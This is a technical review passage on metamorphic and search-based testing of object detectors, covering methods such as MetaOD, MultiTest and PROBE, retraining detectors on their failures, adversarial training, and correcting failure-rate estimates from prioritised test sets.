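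A tester cannot try every possible change to an image. Moving one pasted object across a photograph in steps of 10 pixels gives about a thousand images, and the tester may have thousands of objects to paste. The tester needs a way to decide which changes to try first.

### Inserting an object

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a COCO photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. The elephant also affected detections of objects it did not touch. The detector no longer found a cup and a book, and it now labelled a chair as a couch.

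MetaOD, which Wang and Su introduced in 2019, uses this weakness as an automatic test:

1. A segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, cuts objects out of a collection of images.
2. MetaOD selects an object that resembles the background of a new photograph and pastes it in.
3. It moves the pasted object step by step towards an object already in the photograph, looking for positions where the detector's answer changes.
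4. It compares the detections in the original and altered images, ignoring the pasted object.

If D(x) is the list of detections in the original image x, and x′ is the same image with object o pasted in, the test requires that

D(x′) without o ≈ D(x)

The two lists only need to be approximately equal because a pasted object can shift other boxes by a pixel or two. MetaOD allows for this with a looser comparison based on average precision.

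Wang and Su tested four commercial detection services and four pretrained models, and found tens of thousands of failures. That total depends on how many images they generated, so it does not show how often the detectors fail. The test needs only the detector's output, so a team can use it on a model from an outside supplier. When Wang and Su retrained a detector on the images that had caused errors, its mAP rose from 9.3 to 10.5. To show that the failures caused this gain, they would need to compare it with the gain from retraining on synthetic images that the detector had handled correctly.

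*Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) altered images to check whether the answers of ten detectors depended on the object or on something else in the picture. MetaOD came later and used a related idea, though its developers described it as the first metamorphic testing system for object detectors. Wang, Yang and Shao (2021) removed objects instead of adding them. *ObjTest*, a tool tried on three sizes of YOLOv5, can insert, remove or replace objects.

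All these tests measure inconsistency, which does not always match error. If a detector misses a pedestrian both before and after MetaOD pastes an object into the image, the test passes. If the detector reports a car that does not exist and the pasted object makes that detection disappear, the test records a failure even though the output has improved.

### Testing objects that the detector already finds

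In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by testing labelled objects that the detector finds correctly in the original image. They call the object under test the base instance and the objects they paste around it inserting instances. In one example, the base instance is a man and the inserting instance is a mobile phone. The test fails if the detector gives the man a different class, moves or reshapes his bounding box too much, or no longer finds him.

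The base objects came from COCO, and each one needed a score above 0.7:

score = P × IoU

An object qualified as a base object only if P, the probability that the detector gives to the correct class, and the predicted box's IoU with the labelled box were both above 0.7. 183,361 objects qualified. For each one, the Kyushu researchers chose objects to insert by size, uncertainty, score and similarity to the background, and tried to keep them from covering the base object.

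MetaOD decides where to paste an object by its distance from the base object's box, but the box around a triangular object contains a lot of background. Wang and colleagues instead used Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heatmap of the pixels that influenced a prediction most. They traced the edge of the most influential region, started with the inserted object far away, and repeatedly halved the distance. This gave four positions, at 100%, 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the starting distance, and they added a fifth at the edge itself. With 100 images for each distance, one base object has 500 tests. Its failure rate is

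F = failed tests / all tests

An object that fails 71 of 500 tests has a failure rate of 0.142.

The Kyushu researchers also measured uncertainty, but from variation between runs rather than from class probabilities as DeepGini does. They used a version of YOLO that randomly switches off parts of the network, so its predictions change from run to run. They added the variance of the class predictions to that of the box predictions, and most of the total came from the box.

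Among objects with similar scores, those with low uncertainty failed more often. High-scoring objects had failure rates close to zero, except for some with low uncertainty. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's least uncertain detections are unreliable and that the model should be trained further on them.

The restriction to scores above 0.7 weakens this conclusion. It keeps only the uncertain detections that were right from the start, which may be unusually robust. The remaining groups are also very uneven in size, with 66,872 objects in the lowest fifth of the uncertainty range and 4,687 in the highest. Wang and colleagues note that the most uncertain objects came mainly from crowded scenes. The detector might depend less on an empty background in those scenes, so adding one more object would change little.

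The Kyushu experiment measured how easily a correct detection becomes wrong, while methods that rank uncertain detections first are meant to find errors in unaltered images. The result therefore does not contradict those methods. It shows that a correct detection with low uncertainty can still fail when something new appears nearby. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little for objects that the detector cannot find.

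### Retraining on known failure locations

The Kyushu researchers then retrained the detector on altered images. In one set of experiments they pasted objects where earlier insertions had caused failures, and in the other they pasted them at random locations. This comparison separates the effect of choosing the location from that of training on images with pasted objects. Before retraining, the failure rate was 0.142.

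| Objects pasted per image | Failure rate, random locations | Failure rate, failure locations | Cases that got worse, random locations | Cases that got worse, failure locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 39.3% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.125 | 40.2% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 38.3% | 26.2% |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.105 | 33.3% | 27.4% |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.114 | 36.4% | 32.4% |

Pasting three objects at failure locations lowered the rate to 0.103, while pasting three at random locations left it almost unchanged at 0.141. Random placement worked best with two objects, which lowered the rate to 0.131. A comparison of each method's best result attributes 0.028 of the 0.039 reduction to using known failure locations. With only one object, the location made almost no difference.

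Even at best, 26.2% of cases failed more often after retraining than before, which Wang and colleagues call overfitting. The average therefore combines repaired failures with new ones, and the balance between them depended heavily on the base object. Retraining on low-uncertainty base objects with low-uncertainty inserted objects repaired 3.45 failures per 100 tests and caused 0.04 new ones. With high-uncertainty base objects, retraining repaired 0.88 and caused 1.83.

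The advantage of failure locations might also be smaller on new photographs. The training images came from photographs on which the detector had failed in the first round of tests, and the second round appears to have used the same photographs. If so, the retrained detector had already seen objects pasted at the locations most likely to cause a failure.

For 36.4% of the data, the failure locations clustered in one part of the image. In an experiment with images of animals, retraining with objects pasted inside the clusters left 7.5 failures per 100 tests, compared with 11.4 with objects pasted at randomly chosen failure locations. However, the underlying counts are slightly inconsistent. Both methods started with the same data, but adding back the repaired failures and subtracting the new ones gives starting rates of 9.0 and 11.3 respectively.

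*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) provides independent evidence that failures cluster. In one experiment, a synthetic robot was placed at random points on the road, and the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO repeatedly missed it in certain parts of the image. Across the experiments, an object's location mattered more than what the object was. A search that uses the locations of earlier failures should therefore find more failures than one that starts again at random.

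### Guiding the search with cameras and lidar

Many self-driving cars combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams and returns a cloud of points. A car inserted into a test scene must have the same size, position and direction in both the image and the point cloud. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, built MultiTest to create these matching pairs and search for insertions that cause failures.

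MultiTest finds the road in the lidar data and chooses a position and direction for a 3D model of a car so that it doesn't collide with existing objects. It then simulates how the car would look to the camera and which laser beams would hit it. MultiTest also hides whatever is behind the new car and adjusts the car's colours to match the photograph.

Each candidate image gets a fitness score, which is higher when the detector's errors are more serious:

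fitness = 0.5 × missed objects + 0.25 × false detections + 0.25 × box error

Missed objects count for more when they are close to the vehicle. If the lidar's maximum range were 100 metres, a missed car at 20 metres would add 0.8 to the first term and one at 80 metres would add 0.2. False detections also count for more when they are close, and the score multiplies their weight by the detector's confidence. The box error is 1 minus the IoU of the worst-placed box.

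MultiTest inserts up to three objects into a scene, making up to five attempts for each. If an attempt raises the fitness, MultiTest keeps the altered scene and starts the next insertion from it. Otherwise it discards the attempt. The search needs labels for the original scenes to calculate the fitness, but nobody has to label the generated ones.

Gao and colleagues tested three camera-and-lidar systems, one camera-only detector and one lidar-only detector. They started with 200 scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset, and ran each experiment five times. The baseline used the same realistic insertions without guidance from the fitness score.

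| Average result | Random insertion | Guided insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AP, image boxes | 11.49 | 18.47 |
| Fall in AP, 3D boxes | 8.95 | 22.80 |
| Missed objects, image boxes | 56 | 80 |
| Missed objects, 3D boxes | 72 | 108 |

Guidance produces harder scenes, especially for 3D boxes. Combining MetaOD with TauLim, a similar tool for lidar, lowered 3D AP by only 3.10. This differs from MultiTest's result partly because MultiTest inserts up to three objects, while MetaOD inserts one per image.

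The search gets slower and succeeds less often as more cars are inserted. In a smaller test with 50 starting scenes, MultiTest inserted one car for the camera-only detector in 88% of scenes, three cars in 56% and six in 26%. The average number of attempts rose from 1.5 for one car to 10.3 for three and 36.5 for six.

The guidance made much less difference to retraining. Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 tests for each system, added 200 of them to its training data and measured AP on the other 800. Average AP was 69.08 before retraining, 84.07 after retraining on randomly inserted objects and 86.17 after retraining on guided insertions. Random insertion therefore produced 15.0 of the 17.1 points gained with guided insertion. The detectors may have learned partly to recognise rendered cars, since the training and test images came from the same generator. The result does not show how much the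 detectors would improve on real photographs of difficult scenes.

### Searching for small changes

In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) look for small image changes that make a detector fail, rather than large ones like pasting in a whole car. The Danish Technological Institute is developing a robot that refurbishes old laptops and has to find the screws before it can remove a screen. If it misidentifies a screw, it may damage the laptop.

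The PROBE method adds a soft-edged patch of colour to the image near a labelled object. Seven numbers describe the patch: two coordinates for its centre, its radius, the softness of its edge, and the change in each of the three colours. The radius runs from 8 to 80 pixels, and each colour can change by at most 48 on the 255-point scale.

The search tries to minimise three quantities at once:

- the detector's average confidence in the correct class
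- the average IoU between the correct-class boxes and the labelled ones
- the size of the change, which is the share of the image affected multiplied by the strength of the change relative to the allowed maximum

A patch that covers 2% of the image at half the maximum strength has a size of 0.01. If the detector gives an object the wrong class, both its confidence and its IoU count as zero, as if the detector had missed it.

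These goals conflict because larger changes usually do more harm, so PROBE uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a range of compromises between them. It starts with 40 random patches, combines and mutates them over 500 generations, and favours those that no other patch beats on all three goals. Isaku and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 802 images and gave random search the same number of attempts, 20,000 per run.

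They tested three YOLOv11 detectors from the institute. One was trained on black screws only, one on screws with other objects, and one on a wider set that included screw fixtures. The failure rates are shares of the patches that each search returned.

| Detector's training data | Failures, random search | Failures, PROBE | Average size of failing change, random search | Average size of failing change, PROBE |
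|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 9.9% | 26.3% | 0.0152 | 0.0112 |
| Screws and other objects | 6.4% | 23.3% | 0.0218 | 0.0135 |
| With fixtures | 1.5% | 10.4% | 0.0152 | 0.0039 |

PROBE found 2.7 to 6.9 times as many failures, with smaller changes. The search favours harmful patches, but it also keeps tiny ones that do little harm because they score well on size, so the 26.3% figure is not the chance that a small patch will defeat the detector.

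The types of failure differed between detectors. The first two most often assigned the wrong class, averaging 7.2 and 5.7 such failures for every 40 patches on an image. Their next most common failure was an ambiguous result, in which several detections conflict over one object (2.0 and 2.6). The third detector mostly misplaced boxes (2.7) and hardly ever missed an object completely. A tester who counted only missed screws would have overlooked most of the failures PROBE found.

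Some failures carried over from one detector to another. On 25 separate images, patches generated against the detector trained on screws and other objects made the black-screw detector fail in 29.8% of cases, compared with 16.0% for patches from random search. In the other direction, the rates were 16.6% and 6.9%. Patches made for these two detectors made the third fail in only 0.8% and 2.4% of cases. Isaku and colleagues suggest reusing old failures to start testing a new version of a model, but warn that passing these tests does not prove that the new version is robust.

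The main experiment used images from the detectors' own training data, so failure rates on unfamiliar laptops might be higher. Isaku and colleagues recommend using the failures to retrain the detectors, but the experiment did not test this.

### Whether the images are realistic

*Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021) argues that a detector's failure on an image that looks unreal to people may not reflect its real ability. Gao and colleagues similarly criticise MetaOD because it has no 3D information about the scene and can produce a car hanging in the air. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that the sharp edges around a pasted object may confuse a detector, and that their images may include combinations of objects that never appeared in training. They reply that people can still recognise objects out of context, though more slowly. They also found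 errors when they copied objects within the same photograph, which kept the combination familiar.

Gao and colleagues measured the realism of their images with Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. MultiTest had an FID of 86.89, worse than the 65.57 for MetaOD combined with the lidar tool. With only one inserted object, MultiTest's FID fell to 62.53, about the same as MetaOD's. FID therefore gives little evidence that MultiTest's images look more realistic. MultiTest's clearer advantage is that its camera and lidar data agree. The inserted object's boxes in the two types of data had an average IoU of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the combined tools.

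Sixteen people ranked MultiTest's scenes against those from three simpler versions of the method, and more of them preferred MultiTest's for the image, the lidar data and the match between the two. This supports including the individual parts of MultiTest, but the comparison left out MetaOD, so it does not show that people find MultiTest's images more natural than MetaOD's.

There is less evidence that the other two methods produce realistic images. The Kyushu researchers compared an inserted object with the background using an image hash, which summarises visual patterns, to keep the object plausible. The hash can match colours and shapes but cannot determine whether a phone belongs beside a man's shoulder. Isaku and colleagues set PROBE's limits with their industrial partner and argue that small changes resemble variations in lighting. They did not ask people to judge the images, and a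 coloured spot only roughly imitates a reflection or a worn surface.

Keeping test images realistic may become harder as detectors improve. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a study by Riccio and Tonella in which people were more likely to judge error-causing generated images invalid when the system under test was of high quality. If a good detector handles most realistic changes, a search that rewards only failure will tend to move towards unrealistic ones. PROBE limits this by penalising large changes, and MultiTest by restricting where cars can go.

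Checking every image by hand would use up much of the labour that metamorphic testing saves. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) train a program to separate valid from invalid images. The program uses several measures of how much an image has changed, and people judge only some of the images. They report average accuracy at least 12.9% higher than the baselines, with 7.5% coming from choosing which images people judge.

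Image generators can also replace cutting and pasting. The experiments in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* used Stable Diffusion, which can paint a new object into part of a photograph. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports that its diffusion method finds realistic failures with much less computation than search. Evidence on classifiers suggests that the right generator depends on the images. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input*, which used 364 human evaluations, simpler generators were good enough for handwritten digits, but diffusion models produced more valid failures on ImageNet's varied photographs.

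### Whether the correct answer stays the same

An inserted object can change the correct answer by hiding another object. If a pasted bus covers a cyclist, the detector is right not to report the cyclist. To measure how much this matters, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images and recorded how often the detections of the original objects changed.

| Positions included | Changed, loose matching (0.5) | Changed, near-exact matching (0.99) |
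|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 75.6% |
| No original object more than 20% covered | 6.7% | 51.3% |
| No original object covered | 4.5% | 22.4% |

With loose matching, most of the changes disappear when the pasted object covers little or nothing. The remaining 4.5% are better evidence of a fault in the detector, because every original object was still fully visible.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several ways in which a pasted object could affect the detection of a distant one. If it partly covers a chair, the detector may no longer find the chair, and non-maximum suppression may then keep an overlapping box that it would otherwise have deleted, which can lead to further changes across the image. A detector also uses features from outside an object's outline. In one photograph, YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. It labelled the cat correctly after the researchers blanked out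 everything else, but random noise outside the box then changed the label to dog. These are still errors, because an object's surroundings do not change what it is.

MultiTest excludes objects that the inserted cars cover by more than 90%. A car that is 85% covered still counts as missed if the detector does not report it, so some of the missed objects in the MultiTest results may be cars that a person would also struggle to see. A lower limit would exclude more of these cases, but it would also remove tests of partly hidden cars, which a self-driving car has to handle.

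The other difficulty is deciding how much change to allow. When nothing is covered, changing only the matching threshold raises the share of affected positions from 4.5% to 22.4%. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which applies insertion and deletion tests to vehicles that share sensor data, warns that requiring identical results produces many false alarms, because the boxes shift slightly.

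Isaku and colleagues report such shifts separately from failures. Among the patches that did not cause a failure, they counted any change in confidence or IoU of more than 0.05 as a violation. For the black-screw detector, 17.8% of these patches changed the confidence that much and 10.5% changed the IoU. For the detector trained with fixtures, the figures were about 1% and 0.02%. A screw whose IoU falls from 0.92 to 0.78 still counts as found, but the shift may be enough to stop the robot from removing it, so they leave the choice of threshold to experts in each field.

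## Retraining a detector on its failures

An image that makes a detector fail does nothing for robustness until someone trains the detector on it. Retraining usually takes four steps:

1. People label the failing images. Corrupted or adversarial copies of labelled images can keep the original labels.
2. The team mixes the failures with images like those the detector first learned from.
3. It trains the existing detector on the mixture for a few more epochs. This fine-tuning takes far less time than training from scratch.
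4. It tests the result on images that played no part in the retraining, including both ordinary images and new examples of the failure.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) describes fine-tuning a robot arm's vision model on images from failed tests and on near-misses in which the predicted centre of a cardboard box was off by more than 1 cm or its angle by more than 5 degrees. The method then reruns the failed tests and counts those that pass as repaired. A model that had only memorised those scenes would pass too. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) sets a stricter standard. A repair must fix future failures of the same type and keep accuracy on a set of benchmark cases. The paper also judges repair methods by how few failures they need, which matters when people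 have to label each one.

### Yue's repair experiments

In a University of Alberta thesis, Yue applied this standard to detectors. Yue added each of the 15 standard corruptions to COCO's test images, at the middle of the five severities. An image counted as a failure if the corruption lowered its own AP. For each detector and corruption, Yue used a random 1,000 failures for training and the rest as the failure test set. The uncorrupted images were the clean test set.

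The seven detectors were Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS, each with a smaller and a larger backbone, and DETR with the smaller one. This gave 105 combinations of detector and corruption. Yue compared seven methods:

- **Failures only** fine-tunes the detector on the 1,000 failures.
- **Combined data** adds clean images to those failures.
- **Mosaic** also uses combined data, but tiles four images into one for half of the training inputs.
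- **MixUp** blends two images and keeps the boxes from both.
- **Recalibrated normalisation** changes the stored averages that a network uses to rescale its features, and leaves its weights alone.
- **Denoising** passes each image through a separate clean-up network before detection.
- **Style transfer** repaints the COCO training images to look like the failures, then fine-tunes on the originals and the repainted copies. Yue simplified it from *DeepRepair* (2020), a method for classifiers that face a kind of damage their developers can photograph but do not know how to simulate.

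The overall score gives equal weight to the clean and failure test sets:

overall gain = (new clean AP + new failure AP) / (old clean AP + old failure AP) − 1

In one pilot test with Gaussian noise, fine-tuning raised AP on the failures from 16.3 to 21.4 and lowered it on clean images from 36.6 to 35.8. The sum of the two scores rose from 52.9 to 57.2, a gain of 8.1%.

The first two numeric columns below show the relative change in AP, averaged over all the combinations tested. Time is for one graphics processor and, for normalisation and denoising, is based on several detectors sharing one repair.

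| Method | Failure images | Clean images | Overall gain | Combinations where best | Hours per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined data | +49% | −2.9% | 10.5% | 72 | 0.33 |
| Mosaic | +46% | −4.3% | 8.7% | 0 | 1.4 |
| Failures only | +49% | −6.4% | 8.1% | 5 | 0.2 |
| MixUp | +29% | −7.1% | 2.3% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Style transfer | +1% | −0.6% | 0.5% | 7 | 9.6 |
| Recalibrated normalisation | +4% | −1.6% | 0.2% | 0 | 0.67 |
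| Denoising | +15% | −6.0% | 0.1% | 21 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning on combined data did best. A few corruptions inflate the 49% gain, especially glass blur, where AP started very low and nearly tripled. For brightness changes, which do little harm, the gain on failures was only 3% to 6%. Combined data gave a statistically significant overall gain in all but two of the 105 combinations, both involving brightness.

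Denoising was the best method for all seven detectors on all three kinds of noise, although it looks useless on average. It failed on most blur and weather, where the network could infer little about how an undamaged image should look. In a pilot test with defocus blur, denoising raised AP on failures from 15.0 to only 15.5. A version trained on matched pairs of damaged and clean images reached 31.9, but a team that collects failures on the road would rarely have such pairs. The network also processed only about four images a second, too slow for a car.

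The quality of the repainted images limited how much style transfer helped. In a pilot test, using it on the full COCO training set raised AP on failures from 16.3 to 16.9. When Yue applied the real corruption to the same training images instead, AP reached 24.6, higher than the 21.4 from fine-tuning on 1,000 failures. A team that can simulate the corruption accurately may therefore gain more from that than from collecting failures.

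MixUp seems to do badly because blending images puts more objects in each one. Yue found that failures already contained more objects than ordinary test images, and that the 114 images on which every detector failed under every corruption contained an average of 16 objects. Blending an image with its own damaged copy, which adds no objects, gave an AP of 21.3 on failures, compared with 18.6 for ordinary MixUp.

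Most of the detectors used stored averages copied from a pretrained classifier and never updated, and recalibrating such a detector directly made it worse. Yue instead recalibrated the classifier on repainted images and copied the new averages into the detector. This helped with changes in contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, but not with most kinds of noise and blur.

The value of these repairs depends on how often the damage occurs. In the pilot test with Gaussian noise, the detector gained 5.1 points on failures and lost 0.8 on clean images. If AP behaved like a simple average over images, the repair would raise average accuracy only if more than about 14% of images resembled the failures. If 5% of a camera's images did, average accuracy would fall slightly, though a team might still accept that if the failures were dangerous.

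### Catastrophic forgetting

The drop in accuracy on clean images is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. A detector uses the same weights for clean and damaged images. Fine-tuning changes those weights to reduce the error on the new training images, and if those are all noisy, the training does not penalise changes that make the detector worse on clean images.

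Yue tracked RetinaNet's AP over about 100 epochs of fine-tuning on images with Gaussian noise. AP on the failure test set rose in the early epochs and then levelled off, while AP on clean images kept falling. Mosaic learns more slowly but showed the same pattern. Continuing to epoch 49 raised AP on failures from 20.8 to 21.3 but lowered it on clean images from 35.4 to 34.4.

Adding clean images slowed the forgetting, because a change that harmed performance on them now raised the training loss. On average, fine-tuning on combined data and on failures alone worked equally well on failures, so the whole advantage of combined data came from a smaller drop in AP on clean images. The difference was largest for DETR with zoom blur, where training on failures alone cut clean AP by 41% and combined data cut it by 7%.

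With zoom blur, training on combined data often did better than training on failures alone, even on the failures themselves. RetinaNet with the smaller backbone gained 91% on them with combined data, compared with 52% from failures alone. This may be because Yue reported the epoch with the best average of clean and failure AP. If clean accuracy collapses quickly, that epoch comes early, perhaps before the detector has learned to handle the blur.

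Choosing the epoch by its test scores also makes all the fine-tuning results somewhat optimistic, since a team would have to choose it with a separate validation set. The reported losses on clean images may also be too small. Yue took the failures from COCO's test images and describes the added clean images as the "corresponding" ones. If these are undamaged copies of the same photographs, and the clean test set still includes them, the detector had already trained on some of the images it was tested on.

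Style transfer almost avoided forgetting because it trained on the entire original dataset again, but it took about 30 times as long as combined data. Yue suggests borrowing methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on new tasks without losing its ability on old ones, but does not test any.

### Training on worst-case inputs

Yue's failures came from a fixed set of damaged images. Adversarial training instead makes new failures throughout training, aimed at the detector as it currently stands. With θ for the detector's weights, the goal is

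minimise over θ: the average over images x of [ maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Compute how the loss would change with each pixel value.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
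3. Cut back any change that exceeds ε, and repeat.

The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. It changes the weights to lower the loss. The attack then has to start again, because the old δ may no longer be the worst one for the new weights.

Li, Chen and Hu found that the backbone's earlier training matters more than the details of this procedure. Backbones normally learn first from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and earlier work on robust detectors introduced adversarial images only after that stage. Li, Chen and Hu started with a backbone already trained adversarially on ImageNet. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, with pixel changes of up to 8 on a scale of 255.

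| Training | Clean images | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The robust backbone improved both clean accuracy and resistance to attack. The result also held on COCO with a limit of 4, where AP under the class attack rose from 18.6 to 25.5 for Faster R-CNN, from 17.7 to 25.2 for FCOS and from 18.4 to 27.7 for DN-DETR. A newer backbone, ConvNeXt-T, raised all three to about 32. On PASCAL VOC, a detector with an ordinary backbone remained well behind even after five times as many epochs of adversarial training.

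A detector can easily lose the robustness its backbone gained in pretraining. Li, Chen and Hu trained the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. At the full rate, with the same optimiser, AP under the class attack was only 21.2, close to the 20.0 from an ordinary backbone. Freezing the backbone gave 30.0. The loss at the full rate looks like the forgetting in Yue's experiments, except that the detector lost robustness instead of clean accuracy.

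Adversarial training is also slow. Li, Chen and Hu used a schedule that computes the updates to the image and the weights in the same pass. Full PGD with ten attack steps took about ten times as long, and its AP under the class attack was only slightly higher, at 32.4 compared with 32.2. Adversarial pretraining takes three or four times as long as ordinary pretraining, but developers can download backbones already trained this way.

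Clean accuracy drops much more than it does with Yue's repairs. On COCO, Faster R-CNN with a standard robust backbone scored 49.3 on clean images, about 21% lower than the 62.2 it scored with ordinary training. A developer who expects fog but no attackers would lose that accuracy in exchange for protection the detector doesn't need.

### Choosing which adversarial images to train on

Adversarial training uses the inner maximum to find the worst version of each image, but it normally gives all images equal weight. Two methods for detectors come closer to prioritisation by changing which errors the attack targets. MTD compares the class loss and the box loss for each object and attacks whichever is larger. CWAT weights objects by how common their class is, so that common classes do not dominate the attack.

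Li, Chen and Hu re-tested MTD and CWAT with a stronger attack. For Faster R-CNN with an ordinary backbone, AP under the class attack was 18.2 with MTD and 19.1 with CWAT, compared with 19.0 for plain adversarial training. CWAT did help SSD with a robust backbone, with 27.7 against 25.2. But the choice of backbone made a much larger difference to Faster R-CNN than either method did. For classifiers, *RobOT* gives better evidence for choosing adversarial images by their loss, although it too doesn't compare this with choosing them at random.

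Some published scores for robust detectors are still unreliable. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes RobustDet as more accurate than MTD and CWAT on adversarial images, but under the stronger attack MTD and CWAT kept an AP of about 20 on SSD, while RobustDet fell almost to zero.

Work from 2026 mostly concerns attacks that differ from those used in training. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack goal, one limit on the size of the change and one loss, which may restrict how well it transfers. It proposes constraining the network so that a small change in the image can have only a limited effect on the output. *AdROD* (2026) tested two adversarially trained detectors against patches on driving images. Neither had trained on the type of patch used in the test, but the detector trained on people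 did noticeably worse than the one trained on stop signs, the class of object tested.

*ARMOR* (2026) masks the background of aerial photographs, for which training data are scarce, and places random patches on the objects. This is the opposite of prioritisation, which would search for the most harmful patches. The paper reports good protection, even against attackers who know about the defence, and less overfitting to the attacks seen in training. When there are few images, training on a varied set of mediocre attacks may therefore improve a detector more than training on a narrow set of strong ones, though masking the background could account for part of the result.

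### Separating selection from extra training

A detector can improve after retraining without the selection having contributed anything. It has trained for longer, on more images, and often on a kind of damage it had not met before. To isolate the value of selection, an experiment needs three versions of the same detector:

1. one with no new images, ideally trained for the same number of extra steps on its old data
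2. one retrained on images chosen at random from the unlabelled pool
3. one retrained on the images that the method ranked highest

The second and third versions must use the same number of new labels, the same old data and the same training schedule. The difference in performance between the first and second versions is then the value of additional data, and the difference between the second and third is the value of choosing that data instead of selecting it at random. Since random selection and training involve chance, the experimenter should repeat the whole procedure several times.

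All three versions should then be tested on three kinds of images. Clean images show whether retraining has caused forgetting. Held-out failures show whether the repair works on new examples of the same problem, and images with unseen kinds of change, such as snow after training on fog, show whether the detector has become more robust in general. The held-out failures should come from a random sample of the pool, because a test set picked by the ranking method would favour the kind of failure that the method is good at finding. Frames from one video have to stay on the same side of the split, or the detector will be tested on near-copies of its training images.

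Yue tested the retrained detectors on clean images and held-out failures, but the failures always had the corruption used in training. The thesis doesn't include a detector retrained on randomly chosen corrupted images. This omission may matter less than it seems, because an image counted as a failure if its AP fell at all. Severe corruption probably lowers AP on most images, so 1,000 random failures would be close to 1,000 random corrupted images.

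One of Yue's pilot tests hints at how random images might compare. Training for one epoch on 8,000 corrupted COCO images, whether or not they made the detector fail, gave an AP of 21.6 on failures and 36.0 on clean images. Training for eight epochs on 1,000 failures gave 21.4 and 35.8, almost the same result with an eighth as many images. But nobody tested 1,000 random images for eight epochs, which might have done just as well.

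*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019), the MetaOD paper, does compare all three versions of the detector. A detector was trained on 900 images, then for another 10,000 steps on the original images alone, the originals plus 900 random synthetic images, or the originals plus 900 synthetic images that had caused failures. The random images were not checked for failures, so some probably caused errors too, which would make the two synthetic sets more alike. The paper reports that adding the failures improved performance, but the evaluation used only 100 images, too few to be confident about a small difference. It also included no separate tests on held-out failures or unseen changes.

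The Kyushu researchers compared failure locations with random ones, and MultiTest's developers compared guided with random insertions, but neither experiment showed how the retrained detectors would handle a different kind of change. Nakaya and colleagues compared selection by predicted errors with random selection and measured ordinary accuracy. DeepView's reported gains still need to be compared with gains from random detections.

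The test on unseen changes is the most likely to give a disappointing result. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types, and fine-tuning on several types slightly lowered performance. If the benefit of fine-tuning does not carry over even from one type of blur to another, a ranking that selects only one kind of failure for labelling could raise the score on held-out failures without making the detector more robust to other changes.

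## What a prioritised test set can measure

When a team labels the images at the top of a ranking, the failure rate among them overestimates the detector's overall failure rate, because those images were selected as likely failures.

Suppose a detector fails on 100 of 1,000 unlabelled images, and the 100 top-ranked images contain 60 of those failures. The raw failure rate in the top 100 is 60%, six times the true rate of 10%. Raw rates also make comparisons between detectors misleading. If a second detector also fails on 100 of the images, but its scores predict failure less well, its top 100 might contain only 30 failures, and it would look twice as good. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) adds that the overestimate is larger for overconfident models.

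### Correcting the estimate

The team can correct the estimate by also labelling a random sample of the lower-ranked images. The 900 lower-ranked images contain 40 failures, so a random 90 of them should contain about 4. Each of the 90 represents ten images, so the 4 failures scale up to 40. Adding the 60 failures from the top of the ranking gives 100 failures in 1,000 images, which is the true 10%.

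The estimate still depends on which 90 images are drawn at random. It would be 8% if they contained 2 failures and 12% if they contained 6. Its standard deviation is about 1.9 percentage points, only slightly lower than the 2.0 points from drawing all 190 images at random from the whole pool. But the team would find about 64 failures instead of 19.

The same idea works when every image has its own chance of selection. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, give the general formula for n draws from a pool of N images, where the same image can come up more than once:

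estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ zᵢ / (N × πᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if the detector fails on the drawn image and 0 if it passes, and πᵢ is the image's chance of being picked in each draw. If all images are equally likely to be picked, πᵢ is 1/N and the formula gives the ordinary failure rate. A failure on an image that was five times as likely as average to be picked counts as one-fifth of a failure.

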